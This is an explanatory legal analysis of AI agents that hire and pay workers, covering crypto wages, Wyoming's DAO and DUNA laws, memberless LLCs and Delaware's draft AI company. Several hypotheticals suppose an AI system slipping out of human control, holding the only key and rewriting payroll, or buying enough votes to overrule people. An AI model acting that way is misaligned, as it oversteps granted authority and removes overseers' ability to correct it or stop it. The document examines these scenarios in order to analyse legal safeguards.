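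Courts look at how work is actually done, so calling someone a contractor in a written agreement does not settle their status. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer on AI agents that hire people, compares several rulings on Uber. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that the company's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. France's top court had changed its position in July 2025, after Uber altered its app.

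The commentary argues that the case for treating a worker as an employee grows stronger as an algorithm specifies the task more exactly and leaves less room for judgment. People hired by software for small, precisely defined jobs could therefore be harder to classify as contractors than people hired by a client who orders a finished product. But someone who photographs one shop front and never works for the same client again looks much less like an employee than someone who takes instructions from a program all day.

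Reclassification can make the employer liable for taxes it never withheld, and for minimum wages and overtime it never paid in money. If a court gave no credit for the tokens, the worker in the example could claim $955 for those two weeks. Federal law normally doubles such awards, so the claim would be $1,910 for work the client had already paid for in tokens. US courts have not settled whether an employer would get credit for tokens, so the size of this risk is uncertain.

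### Germany, China and Dubai

Germany's Federal Labour Court allowed wages in crypto in April 2025, within limits. Fingerle (2025) summarizes the case of a woman whose employer had agreed to calculate her commissions in euros and pay them in Ether, Ethereum's token. The employer paid no commission until the job ended in December 2021, and then paid in euros. She demanded 19.194 Ether for two months of 2020. Ether's price had risen steeply by then, and the employer argued that German law required payment in euros anyway.

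The court agreed that crypto is not money but held that an employer can transfer it as a benefit in kind, like a company car, if that is in the employee's interest. The employer must still pay in money the part of the wage that German law protects from creditors. Otherwise an employee might have to sell tokens or claim welfare to cover daily needs. The court sent the case back to have the protected amount recalculated.

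Chinese courts have been stricter, with varying effects on workers. China Justice Observer's *China Prohibits Paying Salaries in Virtual Currency* (2022) reports that a Beijing court ordered a company that had paid an employee in virtual currency to pay the employee more than 270,000 yuan in salary and bonus. The court held that employers must pay wages in legal tender, which does not include USDT.

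The same principle prevented an engineer in Shenzhen from recovering wages owed in USDT. According to ChainCatcher's *The Qianhai Court in Shenzhen ruled on a wage payment dispute case* (2024), the engineer claimed to have agreed a monthly salary of 20,000 yuan by bank transfer and 25,000 yuan in USDT. The company ended the contract after two months without paying the USDT. The court awarded 10,000 yuan for unlawful dismissal but nothing for the tokens, and a higher court upheld the ruling. A ban meant to protect wages therefore let the employer avoid paying more than half of the salary the engineer claimed.

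In 2024, a Dubai court ordered an employer to hand over unpaid tokens as well as money under a contract that provided for a salary in dirhams plus 5,250 EcoWatt tokens. The court had refused a similar claim in 2023 because it lacked a precise value for the tokens, as van Zyl reports in *Dubai court ruling on cryptocurrency wages sparks debate*. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the 2024 ruling applies. Employers in the United Arab Emirates must register salaries with the state's Wage Protection System, which operates only in dirhams, according to LexisNexis' *Dubai* (2024). The ruling may therefore mean only that tokens can supplement a salary in dirhams.

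None of these rulings lets an employer replace an employee's whole wage with stablecoins. Germany and Dubai permit tokens alongside money, while Chinese courts refuse to recognize tokens as wages at all.

### When the wages do not arrive

Workers in the United States can complain to a state or federal labor agency, or sue. Government enforcement and class actions returned almost $1 billion to workers in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Nearly $1 billion in stolen wages was recovered for workers in 2025*. But an agency needs someone to send an order to, and a worker can collect only if the employer has assets that a court can reach.

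An identifiable employer helps a worker enforce a promise of payment in tokens. In Taipei District Court's *臺灣臺北地方法院民事判決* (2026), a technology manager had received most of their salary in USDT since April 2023 and later agreed to leave in return for 700,000 USDT. The company refused to pay, and in July 2026 the court ordered it to pay US$700,000 plus interest. The manager had a signed agreement with a registered company, whose head had negotiated the departure and could answer for it in court.

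The two sides also disagreed over about 32,700 USDT that the company had sent on Ethereum, although the manager used a wallet on another network. The company said the manager could recover the tokens with the same secret key. The court didn't decide the point, because the manager had given up any claim to back pay in the exit agreement. A blockchain record that tokens moved doesn't necessarily settle whether the employer has paid.

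When a company no longer exists, the law sometimes lets workers pursue someone connected with it. The Beijing employee sued two shareholders after the company was struck off the register. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2025 that affiliated companies may share liability for unpaid wages if there is no written contract, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court clarifies employment boundaries*. From January 2027, Connecticut will make construction contractors liable for wages their subcontractors fail to pay, according to Employment Law Worldview's *US State Law Roundup*. Members of a DAO without a legal wrapper may be personally liable for its debts.

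These remedies all depend on finding another person or company. If an AI agent posts a job and doesn't pay, JURIST's commentary suggests three possible defendants: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform that carried the job. A worker hired directly from a self-hosted wallet may be unable to identify any of them. Higher penalties don't solve this problem, because the worker must first win an award against somebody. Mondaq's *New State Labor and Employment Laws Now in Effect* reports that California now triples penalties on some wages that stay unpaid for more than 180 days after the time for appeal.

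A worker may be able to see unpaid wages in the employer's wallet but have no way to collect them. A court can order a transfer, but only the holder of the secret key can sign it. The stablecoin's issuer may be the only company within the court's reach that can do anything about the tokens. The best practical protection is to limit how much work goes unpaid at any time. A worker paid weekly risks a week's wages instead of a month's, and one paid in advance risks none. An employer that nobody can sue would probably have to offer such terms to attract careful workers, which would tie up more of its money before it received any work.

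## Wyoming's DAO laws and the requirement of human control

If a DAO is registered as a legal entity, its workers have an organization to sue for their wages. For about eight months after Wyoming's DAO LLC law took effect in 2021, founders could put software in charge of a DAO LLC. In March 2022, legislators returned management to the members and made the loss of human control a reason to dissolve the company. In 2024, they added a second type of entity, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), which has no such rule.

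### The 2021 law, section by section

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) took effect on July 1, 2021. It adds to the state's ordinary LLC law, which still applies wherever the two do not conflict. An LLC becomes a DAO by including a statement that it is a DAO in its articles of organization, the founding document it files with the state.

Under section 17-31-105, "any person" may form a DAO LLC by signing the articles and delivering them to the secretary of state. The company must have at least one member, but the founder need not be one. It also needs a registered agent in Wyoming to accept legal papers. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's FAQ, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021), the founder can live anywhere, the filing fee is $100, and the minimum annual fee is $60.

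Section 106 requires the articles to include a public identifier, such as a blockchain address, for any smart contract the DAO uses directly to run itself. A worker could use the identifier to look up the contract and see what it has paid out, but may still not know who wrote the code or who can change it.

Section 109 gave management of a "member managed" DAO to its members and of an "algorithmically managed" DAO to the smart contract, unless the articles or an operating agreement provided otherwise. The secretary of state's office told applicants that this was how a DAO differed from a standard LLC, which human members or managers run.

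An algorithmically managed DAO could form only if its smart contracts were upgradeable. Code on a blockchain can be permanent, so a faulty payroll contract might otherwise keep paying the wrong address until its tokens ran out. The law did not require a human to have the power to upgrade the contracts.

Section 115 gave a DAO's smart contract priority over its founding articles when the two conflicted. If the articles required a member vote on any payment over $10,000 but the smart contract sent $50,000 without one, the smart contract would prevail. In comments on a draft of the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), legislative staff asked whether the rule would authorize a smart contract to violate the articles. Legislators kept the rule but exempted the basic statements the law requires, including the company's status as a DAO and the identifier of its smart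 contract.

The members of an algorithmically managed DAO had few ways to stop it. The supplement let a majority of members dissolve a DAO only if it was member managed. An algorithmically managed DAO ended if its fixed term ran out, if an event named in its code or founding documents occurred, if it approved no proposals or took no action for a year, or if the secretary of state found that it no longer had a lawful purpose. Software that made one payment a year could probably have kept one in existence indefinitely. The members' position was also unclear, because every DAO had to have a member but the law defined a "membership interest" only for member-managed DAOs.

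Even this version required someone to sign the articles, a member, and someone to accept service of lawsuits, but none of them had to run the business.

### Why legislators brought the members back

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed the choice between the two kinds of DAO. A DAO is now managed either by its members or by its members and smart contracts together, and its articles must state how much of the management smart contracts will do. That statement is among those that override code, so a smart contract cannot lawfully do more of the managing than the articles allow. Every smart contract a DAO uses must now be upgradeable.

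The new management rule required a change of management at any company run solely by its smart contract, although the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's staff summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, describes the rule as a clarification.

The amendment also added grounds for dissolution. Under the Wyoming Statutes' *Dissolution*, a DAO must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person" or if all its members withdraw. A majority of members can now vote to dissolve any DAO. Under the 2022 act, "any interested party" may ask a court to dissolve a DAO when one of the listed events has occurred, and the court must order the dissolution if it finds that the event occurred.

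The clause came out of several months of committee work. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2021), the legislature's blockchain committee discussed a draft in September 2021 that already no longer distinguished between member-managed and algorithmically managed DAOs. Three law professors were among the working group members who proposed changes. The committee decided that a court, not the secretary of state, should order dissolutions.

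A later draft, the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022), still let people petition the secretary of state, who would have had 90 days to investigate and respond. A staff comment explained that the petition offered another route to dissolution if the regular ones failed, for example "in the event no natural human remained in control of the DAO". Staff also offered alternative wording that sent petitioners to a court. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2022), the committee adopted the staff's alternative on January 25, 2022 and agreed to sponsor the bill.

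Legislators were therefore dealing, at least in part, with abandoned DAOs. Most of the ways to dissolve a DAO under the 2021 law depended on members voting or on code working as planned, and neither helps if the members have left and the code keeps running. The minutes of the two meetings record no reason for ending management by software alone, and they do not mention AI in connection with DAOs. But the wording of the clause covers a business run by an AI system as well as one abandoned by its founders.

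### What counts as control

Wyoming's DAO law defines "smart contract" and "membership interest" but not "control". The word could mean the legal right to run the company, the practical ability to change what its software does, or the work of running it.

A hypothetical translation agency is organized as a DAO LLC, and its only member, Dana, holds the key that can upgrade its smart contracts. An AI system finds customers, hires 200 freelance translators and pays them in USDC. In the first year Dana reads the system's proposals and blocks some, which counts as controlling the company under any interpretation of the human control requirement.

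In the second year, Dana approves everything without reading it. Dana could still replace the code at any time, and a court could reasonably hold that this is enough human control, because the clause does not mention taking part in decisions. A bank might decide otherwise about the same company, because FinCEN expects more of a control person than the power to replace the code.

In the third year, Dana loses the key. Nobody can upgrade the contracts anymore, which breaks a separate rule, and Dana cannot stop the payments. Dana still has a member's legal right to manage the company but can do little with it. The case for dissolution would be even stronger if the AI system held the only copy of the key and used it to rewrite the payroll.

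If 5,000 people each hold a small share of a DAO's votes, they control the organization together, but none of them controls it alone. On a literal reading of "at least one", many widely held DAOs would have to dissolve, which a legislature trying to attract DAOs is very unlikely to have intended. A court would more likely accept collective control. It would then need evidence that people directed the votes, because a program can also vote from a wallet.

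A company that software controlled from its first day could also argue that the words "no longer" do not apply to it, because it was never under human control. That defense would probably fail, because the law now puts members in charge of every DAO LLC.

### Who would notice and who would sue

The DAO law does not require a company to report regularly on who controls it. A DAO that loses its last human controller can report this by checking a box on the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Limited Liability Company Statement of Intent to Dissolve* (2022). The company must pay $60, and a person with authority from the company must sign the form, but a DAO with no human in control is the least likely to have such a person.

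Outsiders would struggle to notice the change. Blockchain records show which key signed a transaction, but not whether a person or a program used it. The registered agent might know more, but that is doubtful. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025) records May 2025 testimony to the blockchain committee by Colin Crossman, who headed the business division of the secretary of state's office. He described concerns about how commercial registered agents record the ownership of DAOs, especially when they use digital addresses. A bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *Duties of registered agents-amendments* (2026), proposed that agents keep the names of all owners of each entity, with some exceptions. These names would help an investigator find a person to question, but an owner does not necessarily control the software.

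The DAO law does not define an "interested party" either. An unpaid translator at Dana's agency, or a member who had lost access to the company's money, would have a good claim to be one. The petitioner would have to show that no natural person had control, which is hard when the company's members may be anonymous. The translator would usually do better to sue for the wages, since a dissolution order does not by itself require anyone to pay the translator.

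No court appears to have applied the clause in the more than four years since it took effect. If one did, the order would end the company's ordinary business as a legal entity, but it would not switch off the software, so a smart contract could keep sending tokens to the translators. The clause is therefore a real obstacle for an organization that wants valid contracts and limited liability, but it would do little to stop a payer that never cared about either.

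### The DUNA

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024), in force since July 2024, created the state's second legal form for DAOs. It requires at least 100 members who have agreed, in writing or through their conduct, to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. The group doesn't have to register with the state. It is a legal entity separate from its members, who are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it.

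A nonprofit association can still be a large employer. A DUNA may run profit-making activities if it spends the profits on its nonprofit purpose or sets them aside for it. It cannot pay dividends, but it may pay members, administrators and outsiders "reasonable compensation" for services. Under these rules, an organization could earn money, hire people and put the surplus back into its work, as long as the work had a genuine nonprofit purpose.

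Administrators are people or companies that the members authorize to carry out particular tasks. A DUNA does not need administrators and can conduct all its governance through smart contracts. An AI system probably cannot be an administrator in its own right, because the act defines a "person" as an individual or a legal entity.

| | DAO LLC in 2021 | DAO LLC since March 2022 | DUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
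| Minimum number of members | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Who manages it | Members or a smart contract | Members, alone or with smart contracts | Members, who may appoint administrators and use smart contracts |
| Filing needed to form it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanent, unchangeable code | Not if algorithmically managed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Dissolution for lack of human control | No | Yes | Not listed, but a court may order dissolution |
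| Profits to members | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed, apart from reasonable pay and certain other payments |

The DUNA act has no equivalent of the natural-person clause, and companies count as persons, so the act does not expressly rule out a DUNA whose members are all companies. In practice, the 100-member minimum may still provide some human control. To use a DUNA, an AI system would have to attract at least 100 members with a say in policy or in choosing administrators. If those members were people and used their votes, they could overrule the AI system.

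The act does not require a DUNA to keep a list of its members or their names. One person can hold many wallets, so a DUNA with anonymous members may have trouble proving that it has the hundred members it needs to qualify, even if it can point to a hundred wallets.

The same anonymity can hinder a worker who sues the DUNA. The worker can deliver the lawsuit to the DUNA's agent or administrator or, if neither is available, to any member the worker can identify. A judgment against the DUNA does not by itself allow the worker to collect from that member.

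### The 2026 amendments

In May 2025, Matthew Kaufman, the governor's liaison to the blockchain committee, told the committee that interest in the DUNA was strong but that people were unsure about the 100-member threshold, conversion to and from other kinds of entity, and registered agents. The committee formed a working group, and the resulting bill, SF0022, became law, effective July 1, 2026.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) makes modest changes. It confirms that an administrator need not be a member, and it automatically converts a DUNA that falls below 100 members into an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association, unless the DUNA's own rules provide otherwise. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* adds that a DUNA that closes down must follow federal law when distributing its assets.

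Nouns DAO auctions a digital artwork every day. Each artwork carries one vote, and the voters decide how to spend the proceeds. In *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association (“DUNA”)* (2025), its lawyer had asked legislators to go further and permit AI agents in administration and governance, as long as human members could override them or revoke their authority. Nouns had recently launched an experimental AI agent called GoverNoun.

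That proposal's test of human control is more usable than the DAO LLC statute's, because a court could check whether members had a working override. The staff summary of the 2026 act does not list the proposal among the changes. *Proposed 2026 Interim Topics for the Select Committee on Blockchain, Financial Technology* (Rothfuss and Singh, 2026) includes plans to consider updates to both DAO laws, and to study AI governance separately, before the legislature's 2027 session.

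### The people behind Uniswap's DUNA

Uniswap is a set of smart contracts for trading tokens, and holders of its UNI token govern it by voting. The Uniswap Foundation's *Establish Uniswap Governance as "DUNI," a Wyoming DUNA* (August 2025) proposed that the voters adopt a DUNA. They approved the plan, and a blockchain transaction put it into effect, creating a legal entity called DUNI without changing the trading contracts or the voting system.

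In the same transaction, DUNI contracted the Uniswap Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the project, as its "ministerial agent" to carry out the proposals that voters pass. It also contracted Cowrie, a firm in Cheyenne, as its administrator. David Kerr, Cowrie's chief executive and a main author of the DUNA law, received a separate agreement covering specific powers. DUNI set aside $16.5 million in UNI for legal defense and taxes and paid Cowrie $75,000 in UNI.

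These outsiders do the work that involves governments and ordinary money. Blockworks' *Uniswap vote opens on Wyoming DUNA* lists Cowrie's duties as tax filings, compliance reports and registration for an employer identification number, which requires a named individual. In the forum thread on the proposal, also titled *Establish Uniswap Governance as “DUNI,” a Wyoming DUNA*, the foundation told voters that it would sell UNI for dollars to cover DUNI's expenses and that the immediate priority was enough cash to meet its obligations. The foundation had previously sold UNI through several trading partners to fund its own operations, and DUNI uses those relationships to obtain dollars.

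Anyone who holds UNI and takes part in governance is a member of DUNI, which does not collect members' identities, so voters can stay anonymous. Members can replace both the foundation and Cowrie, whose term runs to the end of 2026, but they would have to appoint someone else to file the taxes.

No one at DUNI has a formal veto over a vote, but the foundation said the administrators would be "highly unlikely" to carry out a clearly unlawful proposal, because the DUNA's liability shield does not protect them from criminal charges. If an AI system acquired enough UNI to win votes and passed a proposal to hire 1,000 people, the smart contracts could send the tokens. People at the foundation or Cowrie would still have to sign the employment contracts and payroll tax returns, and they could refuse if they thought the scheme was illegal.

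### Registrations and bank accounts

Few organizations have chosen a DAO LLC. The secretary of state's office counted 130 active ones at the end of 2021, six months after the law took effect, and 472 in May 2025. Crossman told the committee that dissolutions had risen at the end of 2024, probably because of uncertainty about the Corporate Transparency Act. Some members may have closed a company to avoid naming themselves, but confusion about the rules could also explain the rise. DUNAs are harder to count because they can form without registering.

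The counts do not show how many DAO LLCs employ anyone or have a bank account. The clearest evidence on banks comes from a DUNA, Nouns DAO, which adopted that form in 2024. According to its letter, the financial technology company Mercury rejected its account application because Mercury could not verify that Nouns was a DUNA. Nouns asked Wyoming to offer optional registration so that banks could check an organization's DUNA status. The summary of the 2026 amendments does not mention this option.

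This is one refusal, described by an applicant that was lobbying to change the law, and other banks may be more accommodating. But Mercury's reason is plausible. A DUNA is easy to form because it needs no filing or list of members, and this also leaves a bank with little to verify. Nouns told legislators that it hoped DAOs would one day not need banks, but that this would take time. It wanted access to banks in the meantime, even though it raises its money in crypto.

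A DAO LLC avoids Mercury's objection because a bank can look it up in the state register and read its articles, but it must still pass the bank's control test. Dana could name someone, even if the bank later doubted how much of the agency Dana ran. A DAO LLC with nobody to name would fail the test, and any interested party would also have grounds to ask a Wyoming court to dissolve it.

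## Whether an organization can exist in law with no human behind it

Wyoming requires human control only for companies that register as DAOs, and ordinary LLC laws contain no such requirement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that many ordinary LLC laws allow a company to continue after its last human member leaves, with software making its decisions. If Bayern is right, an organization with no human principal could sign employment contracts in its own name without using the DAO laws.

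### A company with no members

Bayern uses "legal personhood" to mean only the capacity to do basic legal things, such as make contracts, own property and go to court. Software lacks that capacity, but an LLC has it. An LLC also has an operating agreement, a private contract about how the company will act, and state laws let the founders decide most of its terms.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes a founder who starts as an LLC's only member and adopts an agreement under which the LLC does whatever a software system determines. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property the system needs, then withdraws. This leaves an LLC with no members and an agreement that gives the software's decisions legal effect.

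Most of this rests on settled law. Every state accepts companies with a single member, and an LLC can own computers and copyrights. A court might find an agreement that defers to software too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts already enforce vaguer contracts and that the founder can make the terms as precise as needed. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 comparison of four countries by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, calls the underlying idea the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". If an agreement can adopt a system's output as the company's own acts, almost any system can run a company. The main dispute is over what happens when the founder leaves.

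The software doesn't have to be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is an online service that takes cryptocurrency from customers and buys them cloud storage. It would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. The founder could retain one in advance, with authority only to defend the company.

A memberless LLC could hire a translator in the same way. The translator would have a contract with the LLC and could sue it for unpaid wages, and the LLC would still have to obey wage and tax law. If Bayern's argument works, the LLC can sign contracts as an employer but cannot pass the bank's control test.

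### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has a second version in case a court insists that every LLC have a member. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Each LLC then has a member, but no human belongs to either. Corporation law restricts a similar arrangement because managers could use a company's votes in itself to keep their jobs. LLC laws typically have no such restriction.

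The arrangement would not help much at a bank, because the company would still have to pass the control test even if its chain of ownership were circular and never reached a person.

A company can also have human members who are unable to act. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. The LLC's agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision, and the organizer pays 20 of them a little more to vote against everything. Four people who support the project could get a similar result by agreeing that nobody may interfere with the software unless all four consent.

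This example suggests that the DUNA's 100-member minimum offers less protection than it seems to. If an association's rules set a high enough voting threshold and Wyoming's courts enforced them, its hundred members could have no practical way to overrule its software.

### Scherer's objection and LoPucki's warning

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in several blog posts and a 2019 law review article that courts would not let a memberless company continue. New York's law defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also pointed out that LLC laws assign management to members and managers, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her". Bayern describes the broader objection that courts would refuse to read the laws as allowing companies run by software, because the result would be too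 absurd.

Bayern replies that the same New York law expressly provides for companies that have lost their members, giving them 180 days, or another period set in the operating agreement, before they must dissolve. A general definition cannot override that specific provision. Virginia lets founders create an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The pronouns are weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

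Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by asking how the question would reach a judge. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors learn about the robot and sue. It is hard to say what they have lost, or who should get the house if the court undoes the sale. A judge would be even more reluctant to rule that the company doesn't legally exist if it had employed 200 translators for a year, because the ruling could leave them with unpaid wages and no employer to sue.

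Bayern has the better argument about the wording, at least in New York, but it is less clear how far that argument extends. Virginia's rule helps lawyers who form companies in advance and keep them unused until a client needs one, and Bayern accepts that these companies differ from one meant to run without members forever. A judge could also honor everything a memberless company had already done, including its employment contracts, and still order it to close.

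Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, was more concerned about the consequences, writing in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. According to Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), LoPucki feared that companies with no human behind them would help people evade responsibility, make illegal activity easier and undermine democratic control. LoPucki wanted legislatures to stop algorithms from forming companies without adequate human oversight.

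Brensing believes that laws on beneficial ownership, including the Corporate Transparency Act, have since addressed some of these concerns. But FinCEN has exempted companies formed in the United States from that act's reporting rules, so a Delaware LLC that lost its last human member today would not have to report that to the federal registry. Its operating agreement is normally private too, so outsiders might not find out until something went wrong.

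### When a Wyoming company loses its last member

Under Wyoming's ordinary LLC act, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Suppose Dana's translation agency were an ordinary LLC instead of a DAO LLC, and Dana withdrew on March 1. If nobody else joined, the agency would dissolve on May 30 without a court order.

After dissolution, the agency would still exist, but it would have to pay its debts, including wages, and distribute what was left. It could keep operating for "a reasonable time" while it did so, and could still go to court. Bayern notes that this stage can last for years and that software could run the company throughout. But the Wyoming act allows the company to continue only in order to close down, which would probably not cover hiring another 200 translators.

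The act also lets the last member's legal representative take charge of closing the company. If the representative does nothing, those who hold a majority of the rights to the company's distributions may appoint someone, and any of them may ask a court to step in. Unpaid workers have no equivalent right under these sections, although they can still sue for their wages.

Bayern argues that the 90-day period in the model LLC act, on which Wyoming's is based, is only a default that an operating agreement can change. A founder could then replace 90 days with 90 years. A Wyoming court might accept that reading, or it might be reluctant to let a private agreement make the rule meaningless. Two companies that owned each other would not need the longer period, because each would always have a member.

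An organization with a human in charge in name only can use the ordinary LLC more easily than the DAO LLC. The 90-day rule depends on whether the company has a member, not on whether that member controls anything. Dana could remain a member for years without ever looking at the agency's accounts or triggering the rule.

The company would still need a registered agent and have to pay its annual fee. If the agent resigned and the company did not replace it, the state would give 60 days' notice and then treat the company as defunct. A company can also lose its standing by ignoring a valid subpoena. Software could easily pay the fee, but registered agents are businesses and can refuse a client that has no human contact.

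No court appears to have decided whether a company can continue indefinitely with no members and software in charge. The closest precedent in the exchange between Scherer and Bayern is a New York railroad case. In 1934 an appeals court described a corporation's dissolution as its "utter extinction", a passage Scherer quoted. Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed the decision a year later and held that a company keeps enough life to defend its right to exist. That ruling helps a company facing dissolution, but the court did not address whether software may run one.

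German scholars have debated memberless companies since 1915. A German limited company can lose its only member by accident, for instance if the member dies and leaves the shares to the company. According to Bayern and colleagues, some scholars consider any step that produces such a company void, while others think it could last indefinitely. The prevailing view is that it may exist for a transitional period before it dissolves. One reason for this view is that a company without members has no body that can make decisions, though Bayern and colleagues think this argument is much weaker if software can make them.

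### Laws that deny AI personhood

By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted bills declaring that AI cannot have legal personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was still pending in June.

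AI was not always the main target of these bills. The Washington, South Carolina and Missouri bills share a list of 11 kinds of nonhuman things that cannot be legal persons, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The Washington sponsor introduced that state's bill three months after voters in one city gave a river legal rights.

More proposals have followed. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

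A law that denies AI personhood does not affect most of Bayern's argument, in which the LLC is the legal person. The bill in the Missouri House, for example, excludes AI systems from its definition of a "person". That would probably stop an AI system from becoming a member of a company, but it would not by itself stop the company's human members from agreeing to follow the system's decisions.

Ohio's bill goes further and would, among other prohibitions, bar an AI system from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly, including any software that can simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving. The bill would make users or developers responsible for harm an AI system causes. Its sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that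 courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed".

Even a strict Ohio law might have little effect on a company formed elsewhere, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. Bayern relies on this rule to argue that one permissive state would be enough. A company run by software could form there and hire people in Ohio, though it would still have to follow Ohio's laws on wages and hiring.

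### Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies

Delaware may become that permissive state, although its proposal would still require every company to have a named owner. The June 2 draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage and a single member would own. The member could be a human or one of several kinds of Delaware entity, including an ordinary LLC.

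In Fortune (2026), John Nay and Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, argue that giving an AI system a legal form creates a defined entity that can be held responsible and made to pay damages. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, Nay co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company. If that is right, the AIC would let founders do openly what they can already attempt quietly. Its principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could sign contracts and file lawsuits, and that the proposal seeks to protect owners from liability for what the AI does.

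The draft rules out Bayern's memberless company. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. An AIC also cannot be a member of another AIC, so two of them could not own each other. The draft does not expressly require that a member be owned, directly or indirectly, by a human, so an ordinary LLC with no human owner might still qualify as a member. But an applicant must name an individual as its contact and disclose any criminal convictions of its key personnel, and a state committee can demand more information before approving an application.

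| | Ordinary Wyoming LLC | Wyoming DAO LLC | Delaware AIC (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as manager | Possible through the operating agreement, if Bayern is right | Only together with the members | Required |
| The last member leaves | Dissolves after 90 days, unless the agreement can change this | Must dissolve | Dissolves at once |
| A human member never intervenes | Allowed | May count as a loss of human control | Allowed, but the member must keep the company funded |
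| The only member is another company | Allowed | A natural person must still have control | Allowed for several kinds of Delaware entity, but not another AIC |

Each AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of capital set by the secretary of state, and the owner's main duty would be to add money when the company runs short. Creditors could enforce that duty, so unpaid workers could pursue the owner for the missing capital. Beyond that, the owner would be liable for the company's debts only if it used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, let the company operate outside its stated purpose, or failed to give it enough capital.

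The capital must be in cash or very short-term securities. The draft defines cash as money, currency or a balance in a deposit account, and does not mention stablecoins, so an AIC that held only USDC would probably not meet this requirement. Holding the capital in banknotes would be impractical, so the AIC would need an account at a bank or a broker, both of which must ask who controls the company. The AIC might be able to name its owner, who can dissolve it and must run it whenever it has no AI manager.

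It is doubtful whether an AIC could employ anyone. The draft allows companies to test their business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity and not an individual. Read literally, this would keep an AIC from dealing directly with people in a test. A court might decide that hiring staff is not part of the test, and the legislature could change the wording, but the current draft suits a company that sells services to other businesses better than one that hires 1,000 people.

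The draft also addresses the problem that fraud normally requires human intent, which Bayern's essay sets aside. It presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. If an AIC promised wages it could not pay, a court could start by presuming that the agent meant to make the promise and intended its foreseeable effects.

Under Delaware's draft law, each test would have to finish within 24 months, the applicant would have to be able to shut down the AI agent, and the law would expire three years after enactment. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature. The draft would also exempt many records that companies give to regulators from the state's freedom of information law. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let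 AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents.

One economic objection to the capital requirement is that such requirements become less effective when owners can create entities at almost no cost. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An owner with 1,000 workers could spread them across 100 companies with little money in each, and if one failed, its ten workers would have no claim on the other 99. If all the companies used the same AI model, a single defect could also cause them all to fail at once. Delaware's committee could refuse such a plan during the test, but a permanent law without a committee would need another safeguard.

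In *The Rights Monster*, Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre (2026) object to AI personhood altogether, calling it "unjustified and disastrous", and recommend that natural persons keep control. Blycha and colleagues would avoid the question by registering AI agents as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified legal persons.

### Limited personhood under a human holding company

Brensing proposes a compromise designed for European company law. An AI system would act through an operating company that could hold assets, sign contracts and go to court. A holding company controlled by a natural person could veto the operating company's decisions or shut it down. Brensing says a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

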